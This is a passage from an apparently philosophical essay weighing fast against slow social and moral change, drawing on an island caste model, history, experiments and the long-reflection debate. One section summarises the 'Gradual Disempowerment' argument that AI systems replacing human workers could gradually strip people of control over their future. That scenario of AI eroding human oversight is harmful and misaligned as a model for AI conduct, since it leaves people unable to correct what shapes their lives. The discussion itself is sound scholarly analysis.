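But the ventilator and the change in medical ethics that followed both seem to have been for the best. Nickel therefore describes a second, qualified account, on which uncertainty does no harm once it is settled that the change is for the best, or when the uncertainty is part of deliberating well. He doesn't choose between the two accounts. The choice matters here because the islands' outcome is good by assumption. If the qualified account is right, most of the islanders' uncertainty may be harmless, in which case it doesn't count against a fast change.

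But the reason for the qualification is doubtful. Nickel finds it strange to say that people are worse off when they move from a bad rule to uncertainty about it. This is less strange if they are worse off in one respect but not overall, as when an operation is good for a patient although the wound hurts. Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, makes this distinction about social disruption, which he regards as bad in one way even when it leads to something better. Nickel also gives a good reason not to let virtue cancel the harm. Parents who have to decide whether to turn off their teenager's ventilator may deliberate with great care, but it is still a terrible position to put them in.

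Lane makes a different objection. He argues that Nickel and his colleagues mistake healthy moral inquiry for disruption. People often learn what is right by arguing with others who have something at stake. He quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks we learn what is right partly by having other people blame us and demand that we justify ourselves. A high-born woman who isn't sure whether she owes her servant an apology may be uncomfortable, but she is closer to the truth than when she was sure she didn't. So some of the uncertainty on the fast island is harmful but worth accepting, and some may not be harmful at all.

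It is also not obvious that fast change produces more uncertainty. Nickel says that people often become unsure which norms apply when one set of values suddenly and noticeably replaces another. He cites the anthropologist Susan MacDougall, who found women in Jordan perplexed about courtship and marriage during rapid economic modernisation. But another of his papers, *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022), describes an imaginary world where people praise chastity one year, get the contraceptive pill the next, and simply start praising reproductive freedom. They have to break some old habits, as people do when they move from the country to the city, but nobody is confused about what the new norms are. The paper also notes that a technology can unsettle people before anyone has used it, so disruption can occur without any change in how people live.

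Slow change can even prolong the confusion. In the sixtieth year of the slow island's reform, a low-born man visiting a strange village may not know whether to use the front door, because some households will be insulted if he does and others if he doesn't. Countries that change the side of the road they drive on do so overnight, because a gradual change would cause crashes. Most moral rules matter less to coordination than traffic rules do, but people still need to know what their neighbours expect, and they may find out sooner if everyone changes at once.

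How much disruption people can tolerate also depends on how much they still agree about. Lane thinks serious disruption occurs when people lose the shared judgments they need to argue at all. The islanders can quarrel about who should lead the prayers as long as they agree on what would count as leading them well. If they no longer agree on that either, it is hard to see how they could make progress in the quarrel.

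### The Crow after the buffalo

The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes an extreme loss of this kind in *Radical Hope*, which Nickel cites as a dramatic example of moral breakdown. The Crow lived on the northern Plains of America, and their idea of a good life centred on hunting buffalo and defending their territory against rival tribes. A warrior could show great courage by planting a stick in the ground during a battle and refusing to retreat behind it. In the 1880s the buffalo disappeared, the Crow moved onto a reservation, and the United States government ended war between the tribes. Many years later, their chief Plenty Coups told his life story to a white friend but would say little about the time after the buffalo had gone, except that "nothing happened".

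On Lear's interpretation, Plenty Coups may have meant this almost literally. A Crow man could still push a stick into the ground, but nothing he did with it would count as holding his position against an enemy, or as failing to hold it. The Crow had understood nearly everything they did, even cooking a meal, by its place in a life of hunting and battle. Once that life became impossible, they lost the standards by which any day could go well or badly.

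In the model, people know what they are adjusting to and only need time, but the Crow did not yet have a new idea of a good life to adapt their habits to. A priest on the fast island might have a milder version of the same problem. If his whole idea of living well was to keep himself pure, he may understand that purity of that sort no longer exists and still not know what to do instead.

It is harder to judge whether a slower change would have helped the Crow. It might have given younger people time to find other ways of being brave while old warriors were still alive to say whether these counted as bravery. Plenty Coups seems to have managed something like this by himself. He drew on a boyhood dream, in which a chickadee survived by listening and learning from others, to persuade his people that a good life was still possible in some form they couldn't yet imagine. But even if the buffalo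 had dwindled over a century, the last hunters would have faced the same loss. Much of the harm also had nothing to do with speed. Settlers and the government took most of the Crow's land, and what followed was not a good outcome that merely came too soon.

### Deaths after communism

The best-known attempt to measure the harm of fast social change concerns the end of communism. Death rates rose in most of Europe's former communist countries in the early 1990s. *Mass Privatization and the Post-communist Mortality Crisis* (King and Stuckler, 2007) reports that life expectancy fell by up to six years in a belt of countries from Estonia to Ukraine. More people died of heart disease, alcohol poisoning, homicide and suicide.

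In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) asked whether rapid privatisation was partly to blame for the crisis. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in 25 countries with the timing and extent of mass privatisation, and tried to allow for other causes. The Ukrainian human-rights group KHPG gives the main results for 1989 to 2002 in *Privatisation raised death rate*. Programmes that transferred at least a quarter of a country's large state firms to private owners within two years were associated with a 12.8 per cent increase in deaths and a 56 per cent increase in unemployment. The researchers thought that as many as a million men might have died as a result.

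They also proposed a mechanism. Many state firms had provided health care and other social services to their workers, so a man who lost his job could lose his doctor as well (Medical Xpress, 2009). Stiglitz has this kind of loss in mind. The same could happen on the fast island. If a high-born landowner had always fed his low-born tenants in bad years, he might stop when they no longer owed him deference.

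Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, used the same data to dispute the claim that privatisation had raised the death rate. John Earle and Scott Gehlbach also reanalysed the data and found that the link disappeared under reasonable changes in method, such as allowing a short delay before a policy could affect deaths.

The wider pattern is also hard to explain by pace alone. IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies* reports that life expectancy fell in all of Europe's former communist countries in the first years of reform, whatever their policies. It recovered in central Europe from 1991 to 1993, but health remained precarious in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus until the mid-2000s. Belarus privatised slowly, keeping most of its large firms in state hands, but its people still went through the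 crisis.

Even if the original study is right, it is weak evidence about the speed of value change, because it is about jobs, health care and ownership. It also can't isolate the effect of speed, since the countries that privatised quickly also privatised differently from the others, and they did not all reach the same outcome. Stiglitz blames the Russian disaster partly on the lack of laws and institutions that a market economy needs, and partly on a privatisation process that people thought illegitimate. A slow but corrupt sale might not have been much better. At most, the study supports the more general point that a change can remove the things people would have relied on to cope with it.

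### Help instead of delay

If the trouble is that people can't adjust in time, one could help them adjust without slowing the change. The fast island could give the priest a pension, train him for another trade, and send someone to teach the high-born how to cook. A supporter of fast reform might say that these measures would remove the harm, and that gradualists blame the speed of change for harm that comes from a lack of help.

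In the model, this sort of help increases a, the rate at which people close the gap. Doubling a from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut the total harm of an instant change from 50,000 to 25,000. To get the same reduction by going slowly, a society would have to spread the change over about 26 years. Doubling a also halves the gap summed over time, which the speed of the change doesn't affect. So if harm is simply proportional to the gap, help reduces it but slowing the change doesn't. By the squared measure, though, help would have to make people adjust nearly four times as fast for the fast island to do as well as the slow one.

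There is some evidence that less official help works. According to the abstract of *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (2009), the link between privatisation and deaths was weaker where more people belonged to a club, church, union or other social organisation. In countries where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to one, privatisation was associated with a rise in deaths of only 3.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that membership removed the harm, because the margin of error ran from a fall of 5.4 per cent to a rise of 12.3 per cent, and the true effect could have been almost as large as the average across all the countries studied. Countries with many such organisations may also have had other advantages, and anyone who rejects the paper's main finding has little reason to rely on this one.

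Some of the help people need is hard to provide quickly. Suppose each island has 600 priests who will lose their livelihoods and one school that can retrain 20 of them a year. On the slow island, five priests a year need retraining, so the school is mostly empty. On the fast island, 120 a year need it, and the last of them won't finish until 25 years after the reform ends. The fast island could build five more schools, but it would have to find teachers while everyone else was adjusting too, and it would have no use for the buildings afterwards. Speed therefore makes help more expensive, but if the island can afford it, the need for retraining gives the priests no reason to want a slower change.

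Other kinds of adjustment depend on other people. A government can pay the priest a pension, but it can't give the islanders a settled sense of what a person in a given position may hope for, because that exists only when most of them share it. No one could have told the Crow what courage would be on a reservation, so they had to work it out themselves. Friends, teachers and leaders like Plenty Coups can make this easier, but there is probably some limit to how fast a whole society can do it, so for these harms help only partly makes up for a lack of time.

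Nickel thinks those responsible should try to prevent uncertainty, mitigate it or compensate people for it, whether it is always a harm or only sometimes. Slowing down is one way to prevent it, and on Polanyi's account the Tudor Crown both slowed enclosure and helped its victims. But as Law & Liberty says of economic change, going slowly has drawbacks too. On the islands, these include the harm that caste does while it lasts.

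A society can also give people time to adjust by warning them. If the fast island announced its reform two years in advance and opened the schools at once, the first priests could learn a trade before they lost their income, and the reform itself could still take only five years. This would prevent much of the hardship, but it would also prolong caste by two years, unless the island kept its original starting date and instead announced the reform and opened the schools earlier.

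## Error correction, and how slow change hides mistakes

Pensions and schools help the islanders keep up with a reform, but they don't help anyone find out whether the reform is a mistake. Suppose that in the first year of change, both islands stop ranking people by birth and start ranking them by their marks in a public examination. Nearly everyone thinks this is fair. A few years later, the islanders notice that they have created a new caste. People who failed the examination marry only one another, and their children sit at the back of the temple. Both islands want to reverse the reform, and the faster an island has been changing, the more it has to undo.

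### Burke and Popper

The politician Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), accused the revolutionaries of destroying things whose uses they did not understand. He says people tend to take their society as they find it, without asking what produced its good features and may still sustain them. He thought Europe's learning and perhaps even its trade had grown up under the protection of the nobility and the clergy, and might not survive without them. He accepted some change, and praised the English for treating their liberties as an inheritance they could add to, so that "in what we improve we are never wholly new". He wanted reformers to rely on experience, watching how each step turned out before taking the next. Philosophy Now's *Edmund Burke and the Politics of Reform* reconstructs part of his case as an argument from complexity: a stable society has evolved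 slowly and has many connected parts, so a radical intervention is very hard to get right.

In the 1940s the philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument with science as his model. He contrasted utopian engineers, who redesign a whole society, with piecemeal engineers, who make small adjustments. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* quotes him as saying that a piecemeal engineer may have ideals for society as a whole, but goes step by step and compares the results he expected with the results he got. Popper thought that we learn only from our mistakes, and that wholesale change makes them hard to learn from. According to Dialektika, he counted wholesale change as an experiment only in the bad sense of an action with an uncertain outcome. If an island changes its schools, temples, marriages and land laws in the same year and people go hungry, nobody can tell which change was to blame. By contrast,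 a man who opens a shop, one of Popper's examples of a small social experiment, soon learns whether anyone wants to buy from him. Popper also thought that a vast reform always produces many complaints, so utopian reformers would have to ignore many of them and would end up ignoring justified ones too.

Popper's engineer corrects his methods while his ends stay the same. To apply the argument to value change, we need to suppose that people can also be wrong about their ends:

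1. People make mistakes about what to value.
2. Many of these mistakes show only when people live by the new values, and only after a delay.
3. Small steps keep a mistake small and easy to reverse until it shows.
4. So slower change in smaller steps is safer.

The examination illustrates the second premise. The islanders could have debated the value of merit for years without seeing what was wrong with it. Living by it brought it into conflict with their belief that no child should grow up despised. They recognised their mistake because they still held that belief. If the reform had replaced all their values at once, they would have had nothing left to judge the new caste by.

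### How far a mistake goes

If a society's values move v units a year in the wrong direction and the mistake takes d years to show, they move v × d units too far. With a three-year delay, a society moving 10 units a year overshoots by 30, and one moving 1 unit a year overshoots by 3.

The difference in harm is just as large. Suppose each society turns back at the same speed it went forward, and the harm in any year is proportional to how far it has gone wrong. The total harm is then v × d², which is 90 for the fast society and 9 for the slow one. Total disagreement between generations and the total gap between habits and values were the same at any speed because the amount of change was fixed. Here the amount of mistaken change depends on speed, so going faster does more harm even without any special assumption about large mistakes.

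A society can also get much the same protection by making sudden changes with long pauses between them. For example, it could move three units in a week and then wait three years to see what happened. It would average one unit a year and never be more than three units off.

It could also try the change in one place first. If one village in twenty adopted equality overnight and was still glad of it three years later, the other nineteen could follow at once, and the whole island would finish two years sooner than the fast island does. Popper's preference for changing one institution at a time supports small trials at least as much as slow change. But some values are hard to test in a single village. A low-born man who is everyone's equal at home is still an outcast at the market in the next village, so the trial can't show what life would be like if the whole island changed.

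### When the end is good

The islands' end state, equality, is good by assumption. A critic can therefore say that there was no error to correct, and that the fast island lost nothing by being unable to correct one.

This objection is right about a society that goes straight to the right values, but a society can also adopt bad values on the way to good ones. Both islands might spend years ranking people by examination before they turn back and arrive at equality. If the fast island took the ranking further, more children grew up despised there, and the comparison of 90 with nine applies to them. The same-destination test doesn't exclude this harm, because it fixes only the starting and final values.

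Where there was no detour, a gradualist can reply that the islanders still have good reason to go carefully, because they don't know in the first year that the end is good. The slow route can then be the wise choice even if the fast one would have turned out just as well, in the way that it is sensible to wear a seat belt on a journey that turns out to be safe. How wise it is depends on the chance of a mistake. If that chance is one in ten, the expected harm is 9 at ten units a year and 0.9 at one unit a year, and the islanders have to weigh the difference against the harm done by delay.

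Another reply is that a good outcome is just luck if the process that led to it could not have caught a mistake. If a man drives through a village with no brakes and hits nobody, the villagers still seem to have grounds to complain that he endangered them.

It seems that the driver wronged the villagers by gambling with their lives, but that the gamble did most of them no harm. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues that exposing people to a risk can itself harm them, but this is hard to believe of a girl who slept through the whole thing and whose life went on as it would have anyway. A better explanation, from John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017), is that the driver took safe options away from people. Anyone who wanted to cross the road could no longer do so safely, even if nobody tried. But the sleeping girl lost very little in this way, and the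 complaint against the driver seems much more serious.

The reformers on the fast island may have wronged people in the same way, but their mistake was starting a reform that nobody could stop or reverse. If they had spread that same reform over 120 years, they would still have been gambling, and with more people's lives.

The islanders might also hold the right values without knowing that they are right, like someone who happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock. If they then live as equals for twenty years and listen to anyone who objects, they will gain good reasons for their values, however they came by them. But if the reform left nobody able to object, they can't gain those reasons, and their equality is less secure than the slow island's, so the two islands have not reached the same outcome.

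### Small steps to a minor peak

Even when the direction is uncertain, small steps don't always lead to the best place people could reach. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus explains why by imagining a landscape in which each point is a possible society, similar societies are close together, and height represents justice. If the landscape is a single smooth mountain, a walker in fog can reach the top by always stepping uphill. But because institutions affect one another, the landscape can be rugged. The walker may then stop at a minor peak because every step from it leads down, even though there is a much higher mountain elsewhere.

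Suppose low-born islanders may neither own land nor testify in court. If they gain only the right to own land, their high-born neighbours cheat them out of it and they lose their savings. If they gain only the right to testify, landlords evict anyone who uses it. The island's justice might then look like this:

| | May not testify | May testify |
|---|---|---|
| May not own land | 40 | 35 |
| May own land | 30 | 80 |

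A careful assembly would try one reform, see that it made things worse, and repeal it, then do the same with the other. By correcting each apparent mistake, it would stay at 40 forever. To reach 80, it has to pass both reforms together, or pass one and accept the worse results until it can pass the other. If it passes them separately, slowness does harm, because a ten-year wait between the reforms means ten years at 30 or 35.

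In *The Transition to a Market Economy* (1992), Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny examine partial price reform in the Soviet Union. When some buyers may offer any price but state firms must pay the official one, suppliers sell to the unrestricted buyers, even if the state firms would have made better use of the goods. Freeing only some prices can therefore make an economy work worse than freeing none.

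Gaus doesn't conclude that societies should leap towards an ideal, because the less a society resembles our own, the less we can say about how just it would be. People on a minor peak may suspect that there is a higher one without knowing where it is. If the landscape is rugged enough, small steps aren't safe either, since even one can make a society much less just. He puts more hope in people with different ideals searching in different directions and learning from one another.

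### The way back

Slow changes aren't always easier to reverse than fast ones, though gradualists often speak as if they were. An island can open its temples to everyone tomorrow and close them next month. But if it stops teaching the language of its scriptures, it may find fifty years later, when the last person who could read them has died, that it has lost the ability to read them for good.

In the earlier example, the society that moves ten units a year in the wrong direction does 90 units of harm if it can turn back. The society that moves one unit a year has gone only three units wrong when it notices, and has done 4.5 units of harm. If it can't turn back, it does another three units of harm every year. After about 28 more years it has done as much harm as the fast society, and the harm continues.

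A law is also easier to reverse than a value. The assembly can repeal the examination in an afternoon, but parents who now despise failure will keep teaching their children to despise it. This may be less of a problem when values change quickly, because nearly every adult still remembers living differently after a five-year mistake. A further problem is how long people should reflect before adopting values that nobody will be able to revise.

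### Mistakes too slow to notice

The calculation of 90 against nine depends on the assumption that a mistake takes the same time to show at any speed of change. That is reasonable if the evidence arrives at a fixed time, as it does when people must wait for a harvest. But a mistake may also have to reach a certain size before anyone can see it. For example, people may think one low-born child is at the back of the temple by accident, but they would suspect a caste if there were two hundred.

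Suppose a mistake becomes visible once it has grown to ten units, and people then need three years to find the cause and agree to reverse course. If we again count the harm done both while the mistake grows and while it is being undone, we get these results.

| Units per year | Years before turning back | Furthest point | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 128 |
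| 1 | 13 | 13 | 169 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 11.5 | 265 |

In the model, the slowest society does the most harm because its mistakes, though never large, last so long. The best pace is in the middle, at about 3.3 units a year, which is the size of a visible mistake divided by the time people need to respond. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real change in values, so we can't apply that figure to real societies. But the model does show that the need to correct errors can be a reason to avoid changing too slowly as well as too fast.

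People also forget where they started. If the islanders compare their lives only with what they remember from five years ago, a society that moves one unit a year never looks more than five units different, and nobody notices the mistake however far it goes. The geographer Jared Diamond calls this creeping normality. He suspects it helps explain why the people of Easter Island cut down their forest, which disappeared over decades. But no record survives of what the Easter Islanders noticed, and archaeologists have disputed much of his account of their history.

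### The self-torturer and Gandhi's pills

People can also go wrong slowly while seeing where they are going. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Each week it seems sensible to take the money, since he won't feel the extra current. Eventually he is in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

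Quinn lets the man try out different settings at the start of each week, so he knows from the first day how bad the high ones are. But he compares each setting only with the next one up. Quinn proposes that he choose a stopping point in advance, at which he has made a good deal of money and is not in much pain, and keep to it even though one more step will still look worthwhile. An assembly that asks each year only whether the latest reform's benefits outweighed its small drawbacks could likewise approve every step towards a society that none of its members would have voted for.

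The blogger Scott Alexander's *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012) describes a case in which the steps also change the person who has to judge them. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. Then someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He could do a lot of good with the money, and he would still be one of the most peaceful people alive, so he accepts. But he now has slightly less reason to refuse the next offer, and if the offers keep coming, he may end up as a murderer.

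Slow change can hide mistakes because the values a person uses to judge each change are also changing. The islander who replaces one value every three years always has nine others to judge the new one by, which a gradualist can count as a safeguard. Gandhi likewise keeps nearly all his values from one step to the next. But by the fourth change, three of the islander's nine other values are themselves new, and each may be a mistake. Small steps give a person more chances to object, but they gradually replace the values that would have led to an objection. An overnight change at least lets the original Gandhi judge the whole change, and he would refuse it.

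Alexander thinks Gandhi should decide before the first pill where he will stop, and set up a penalty for going further. Parfit's young Russian had the same idea when he signed away his land and asked his wife to hold him to it. However, a fixed limit stops good changes as well as bad ones. A high-born islander who resolved in her youth never to eat with her servants would have kept herself from coming to value equality. Gandhi, unlike the islander, has some reason to trust the values he is protecting, and anyone who uses this defence needs one.

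### Experiments on gradual cheating

The best-known experiments on whether people overlook slow wrongdoing are in Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009). In one, 76 people saw pictures of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. They could approve an estimate by signing a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. They earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved, but a computer had a one-in-ten chance of checking it and would fine them $5 if it was too far out. For half of the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups then saw the same inflated estimates for the last six rounds.

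People who had seen the estimates rise gradually approved 52 per cent of the inflated ones, compared with 24 per cent among those who had seen a sudden rise. In a second study, with 74 people, the gradual group approved 43 per cent of estimates in the first two inflated rounds and the abrupt group approved 12 per cent. These participants then guessed the amounts and earned more for accuracy. Their guesses averaged $11.14 after a gradual rise and $10.23 after a sudden one, so the gradual rise may have partly changed what people believed and not just what they were willing to approve. But the first study also suggests that people get used to sudden changes, since approval in the abrupt group rose from 3 per cent for the first inflated estimate to 37 per cent for the sixth.

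These results are now very weak evidence. On Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers report on the data behind papers they wrote with Francesca Gino, Max Bazerman says he took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper and that it did not confirm the original results. He wrote in February 2025 that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that the university dismissed her that May after an investigation into alleged misconduct. According to Particle.news' *Harvard Revokes Francesca Gino's Tenure Over Data Manipulation Allegations*, the investigators concluded she had manipulated data in at least four studies between 2012 and 2020, all later than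 this paper. Byrne (2025), in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, quotes her denying any academic misconduct. The failed replication is a reason to doubt the 2009 results whatever the truth about the later studies.

*The Slippery Slope* (2015) tested whether people's own cheating grows by small steps. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that people cheated at twice the rate of the others when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew. According to Big Think, half of the people in the gradual group cheated when it earned them 25 cents a problem, and 60 per cent did in the final round, when it earned them $2.50. Among people who had no chance to cheat in the first two rounds, only about 30 per cent cheated in the last. That comparison doesn't show whether the small steps mattered or just the practice in cheating.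 *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) still lists gradual change among the things that may help people to stop applying their moral standards to themselves. But people who cheat for a few dollars in a laboratory may know that it is wrong, so these findings don't show whether a society would notice its values getting worse over fifty years.

### Losing the power to correct

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including Ammann, describes how slow change might remove people's ability to correct it. It observes that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems come to do this work better and more cheaply, firms and governments will need people less and have less reason to attend to what they want. Those that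 hold back from replacing people may lose out to competitors. Firms that no longer depend on workers can also use their wealth to influence the laws that affect everyone else. People might eventually lose control over their future permanently, even though no AI system had seized power and no single step had looked disastrous.

This resembles Gandhi's pills, except that each step reduces people's power to object, and perhaps also their wish to. An assembly that meets every year doesn't protect people if its votes matter less each year.

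Critics reply that people would not be so helpless if AI systems did what their users wanted. Voters and shareholders could ask their own systems where events were leading and how to prevent it, and they would still have their votes and shares while they decided. Defenders of the argument answer that good advice doesn't solve the problem of competition. A firm that learns that everyone would be better off if all firms slowed down may still go bankrupt if it slows down alone. That is true, but people have sometimes solved such problems through laws and treaties, and they would have many years to try. The argument describes how people could lose control but gives little idea of how likely that is. Since the outcome it describes is bad, it also can't show that a slow route to good values is worse than a fast one. It does challenge the assumption that people who go slowly can always turn back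 later.

### What correction needs besides time

The slow island has 120 years to notice that the examination has created a new caste. But if nobody wrote down what the reform was for, the islanders may compare each year only with the year before. They could guard against this by recording at the start what they expect to happen and what would count as failure, as Popper's engineer must do before he can compare his results with anything. They could also agree on a date to compare the island with how it was before the reform.

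Someone also has to be able to report the mistake. The families at the back of the temple knew about the new caste long before the assembly did, so much of the three-year delay was the time it took for anyone to listen to them. In the simpler model, where harm is v × d², halving the speed of change halves the harm of a mistake, but halving the delay cuts it to a quarter. A society that moves ten units a year and learns of its mistakes in six months does 2.5 units of harm, compared with nine for a society that moves one unit a year and takes three years. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted both the people and the institutions of an open society to share the critical spirit of science. An island that punishes complaints gives up the advantage of learning about its mistakes early, even if it changes slowly.

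Listening helps only if someone can act on what they hear. The assembly needs the authority to stop the reform, and the islanders need to keep what they would need to reverse it, such as their old schools or people who can still read the scriptures. Those who profit from the new arrangement, such as the examiners, will probably think it is going well, so they shouldn't have the only vote on whether it has failed.

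Listening to people can't shorten some delays in discovering mistakes. To learn how children turn out when their parents have never believed in rank, the islanders have to wait for the children to grow up. A five-year reform will be over long before that evidence arrives, so the fast island can protect itself only by keeping the reform reversible for a generation. The slow island will have completed about a sixth of its change when the first of those children turn twenty.

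## Time to reflect before values are settled

Both islands keep birth registers that record every family's rank. Once the islanders value equality, someone proposes burning the registers so that nobody can bring caste back. If burning them is a mistake, perhaps because the islanders will later want to compensate the families that caste impoverished, they can't correct it afterwards. Correction happens after people have acted on a value and seen the results, which is too late when the commitment is permanent. Their only safeguard then is to reflect before they commit themselves.

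A society can reflect for a long time and still change quickly. An island could debate caste for 115 years without changing any rules, then abolish it in five. It would finish in the same year as the slow island but change as abruptly as the fast one. The need for reflection is therefore a reason to wait before changing. It is a reason to change gradually only if people have to live through part of a change to judge the rest.

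### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity as a whole should wait in this way. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three stages. Humanity first makes extinction and other permanent disasters very unlikely. It then takes its time to "reflect upon what we truly desire", as Ord puts it in a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*. It begins vast, irreversible projects, such as settling other stars, only after this long reflection. Ord doesn't think humanity must answer every question first, but he wants it to be confident of its broad direction before each irreversible step.

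The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* collects suggestions for how long this reflection might take, ranging from centuries to a million years. In an interview quoted in Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. He says 10,000 years is "absolutely nothing" if humanity may last for billions of years.

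The proposal matters most if lock-in is possible, meaning a state in which people can no longer revise their values or would find it prohibitively difficult. Any mistake built into such a state would last as long as the state did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes technologies that might produce lock-in. A religious believer could alter her own brain so that she would hardly ever doubt her faith, and do the same to her children. Two countries could bind their automated armies to a treaty that would enforce itself indefinitely, even if both came to regret it.

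A rough calculation shows how the length of a commitment affects how long people should think about it. Suppose a society that decides today has a 40 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, and every 50 years of reflection halve that chance. A wrong choice wastes every year it stays in force, and each year of reflection costs one year of the better life that could already have begun. If the choice stays in force for N years, the expected loss after t years of reflection is

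t + 0.4 × N × 2^(−t/50)

The best time to stop is when this loss is smallest.

| How long the choice stays in force | Best length of reflection |
|---|---|
| 20 years | None |
| 1,000 years | 124 years |
| 1 million years | 622 years |
| 1 billion years | 1,120 years |

On these assumptions, the islanders should try a reform without delay if they could abandon it after 20 years, but they should think for centuries about one that would bind their descendants for a million years. MacAskill's 10,000 years would be about right for a billion-year commitment if halving the chance of error took 500 years instead of 50.

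The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that the proposal depends on reflection continuing to remove errors. If everyone shares a blind spot, so that the chance of error never falls below 10 per cent, the society in the table should stop reflecting after 100 years, even if its choice will last a billion years, because waiting longer would only delay the choice.

### What people do with the time

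Time lets people, among other things, take more steps of thought. An islander may believe both that all souls have equal worth and that low-born families should stay out of the temple, and take years to notice that these beliefs conflict. Faster minds would notice sooner. Stocker considers an extreme case, using figures from the argument that we may be living in a simulation. All humans who have ever lived have performed about 10³⁶ mental computations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. If reflection were only computation, such a machine could repeat the whole history of human thought in a millionth of a second.

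But people also learn what to value by living. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that people should be free to try different "experiments of living" to find out in practice what different lives are worth. Elizabeth Anderson, in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), treats Mill's own youth as one such experiment. His father brought him up on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that one pleasure is better than another only if there is more of it. When he was 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for happened at once. He realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. Reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover. Anderson argues that Bentham's theory could not explain either the crisis or the recovery, and that Mill had good reason to adopt a theory on which some pleasures are of a higher kind.

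One man's depression is weak evidence against a theory of value, since it may have had other causes. But Mill had to grow up living by the theory to find out what that was like, and it is hard to see how he could have found out at 12 by thinking harder.

Faster thinking can therefore shorten reflection only up to a point. Suppose it takes 60 years of argument and 40 years of watching how people live to settle whether equality is better than caste. Minds that think ten times as fast would need 46 years, and even minds that think a thousand times as fast would need slightly more than 40.

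Trying several ways of life at once helps more. If twenty villages each live by different rules, the islanders can learn in one year what would otherwise take twenty. But they still can't learn in a year whether people who marry across rank are happy in old age. A society of minds whose whole lives ran a thousand times faster could learn this, because its members could marry and grow old within a month. It would still have to wait for the harvest, like the fast minds described earlier, because crops would grow no faster.

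Stocker has a related doubt about leaving moral philosophy to a machine, and suggests that a thinker's circumstances may be the source of what is best in their work as well as its faults. Thucydides wanted his history of the Peloponnesian War to be "a possession for all time", but he could write it only because he lived through that war. People usually treat circumstances as a source of error, as when they blame Aristotle's defence of slavery on his society.

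Reflection also needs people who disagree because they grew up differently. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each of 101 people has a 60 per cent chance of finding it. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if they all learned the same prejudice from the same teachers, and so are right or wrong together, asking all 101 is no better than asking one. Similarly, a million fast copies of a single priest would produce many arguments, but they would all miss the same considerations he does.

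More time doesn't necessarily provide this kind of disagreement. If an island abolishes caste all at once, the first adults who never lived under it appear 20 years later. If people live to 80, everyone who was an adult under caste has died after 60 years. Between those two points, the islanders can hear from both groups. After that, the debate may become narrower as it goes on, unless some villages have kept the old rules or tried new ones. People might learn less from ten thousand years of discussion in a uniform society than from one generation of living in many different ways.

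### Keeping the world waiting

People may be unable to reach the long reflection without first making some of the choices it is meant to inform. Stocker says that removing the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Either could last indefinitely. MacAskill also allows that people might enhance their own minds before the reflection begins, but whether to alter human nature is one of the main questions they would have to consider.

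People would also have to keep the agreement. Stocker points out that a group expecting huge gains from settling the galaxy first would have a reason to start early, and others who foresaw this would have a reason to start even earlier. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop them. The long wait makes this worse. Stocker puts 10,000 years at 500 generations. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the agreement, the agreement has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting that long. Each generation would have to be 99.9 per cent reliable to raise that chance to 60 per cent, and a political order that dependable would be hard to tell apart from lock-in.

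Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, doubts that anyone could identify the irreversible choices in advance. According to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he thinks that many small, related choices often add up within decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. For example, the language of the islands' scriptures could die out without anyone voting to abandon it. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much more control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would deserve to be called "world government".

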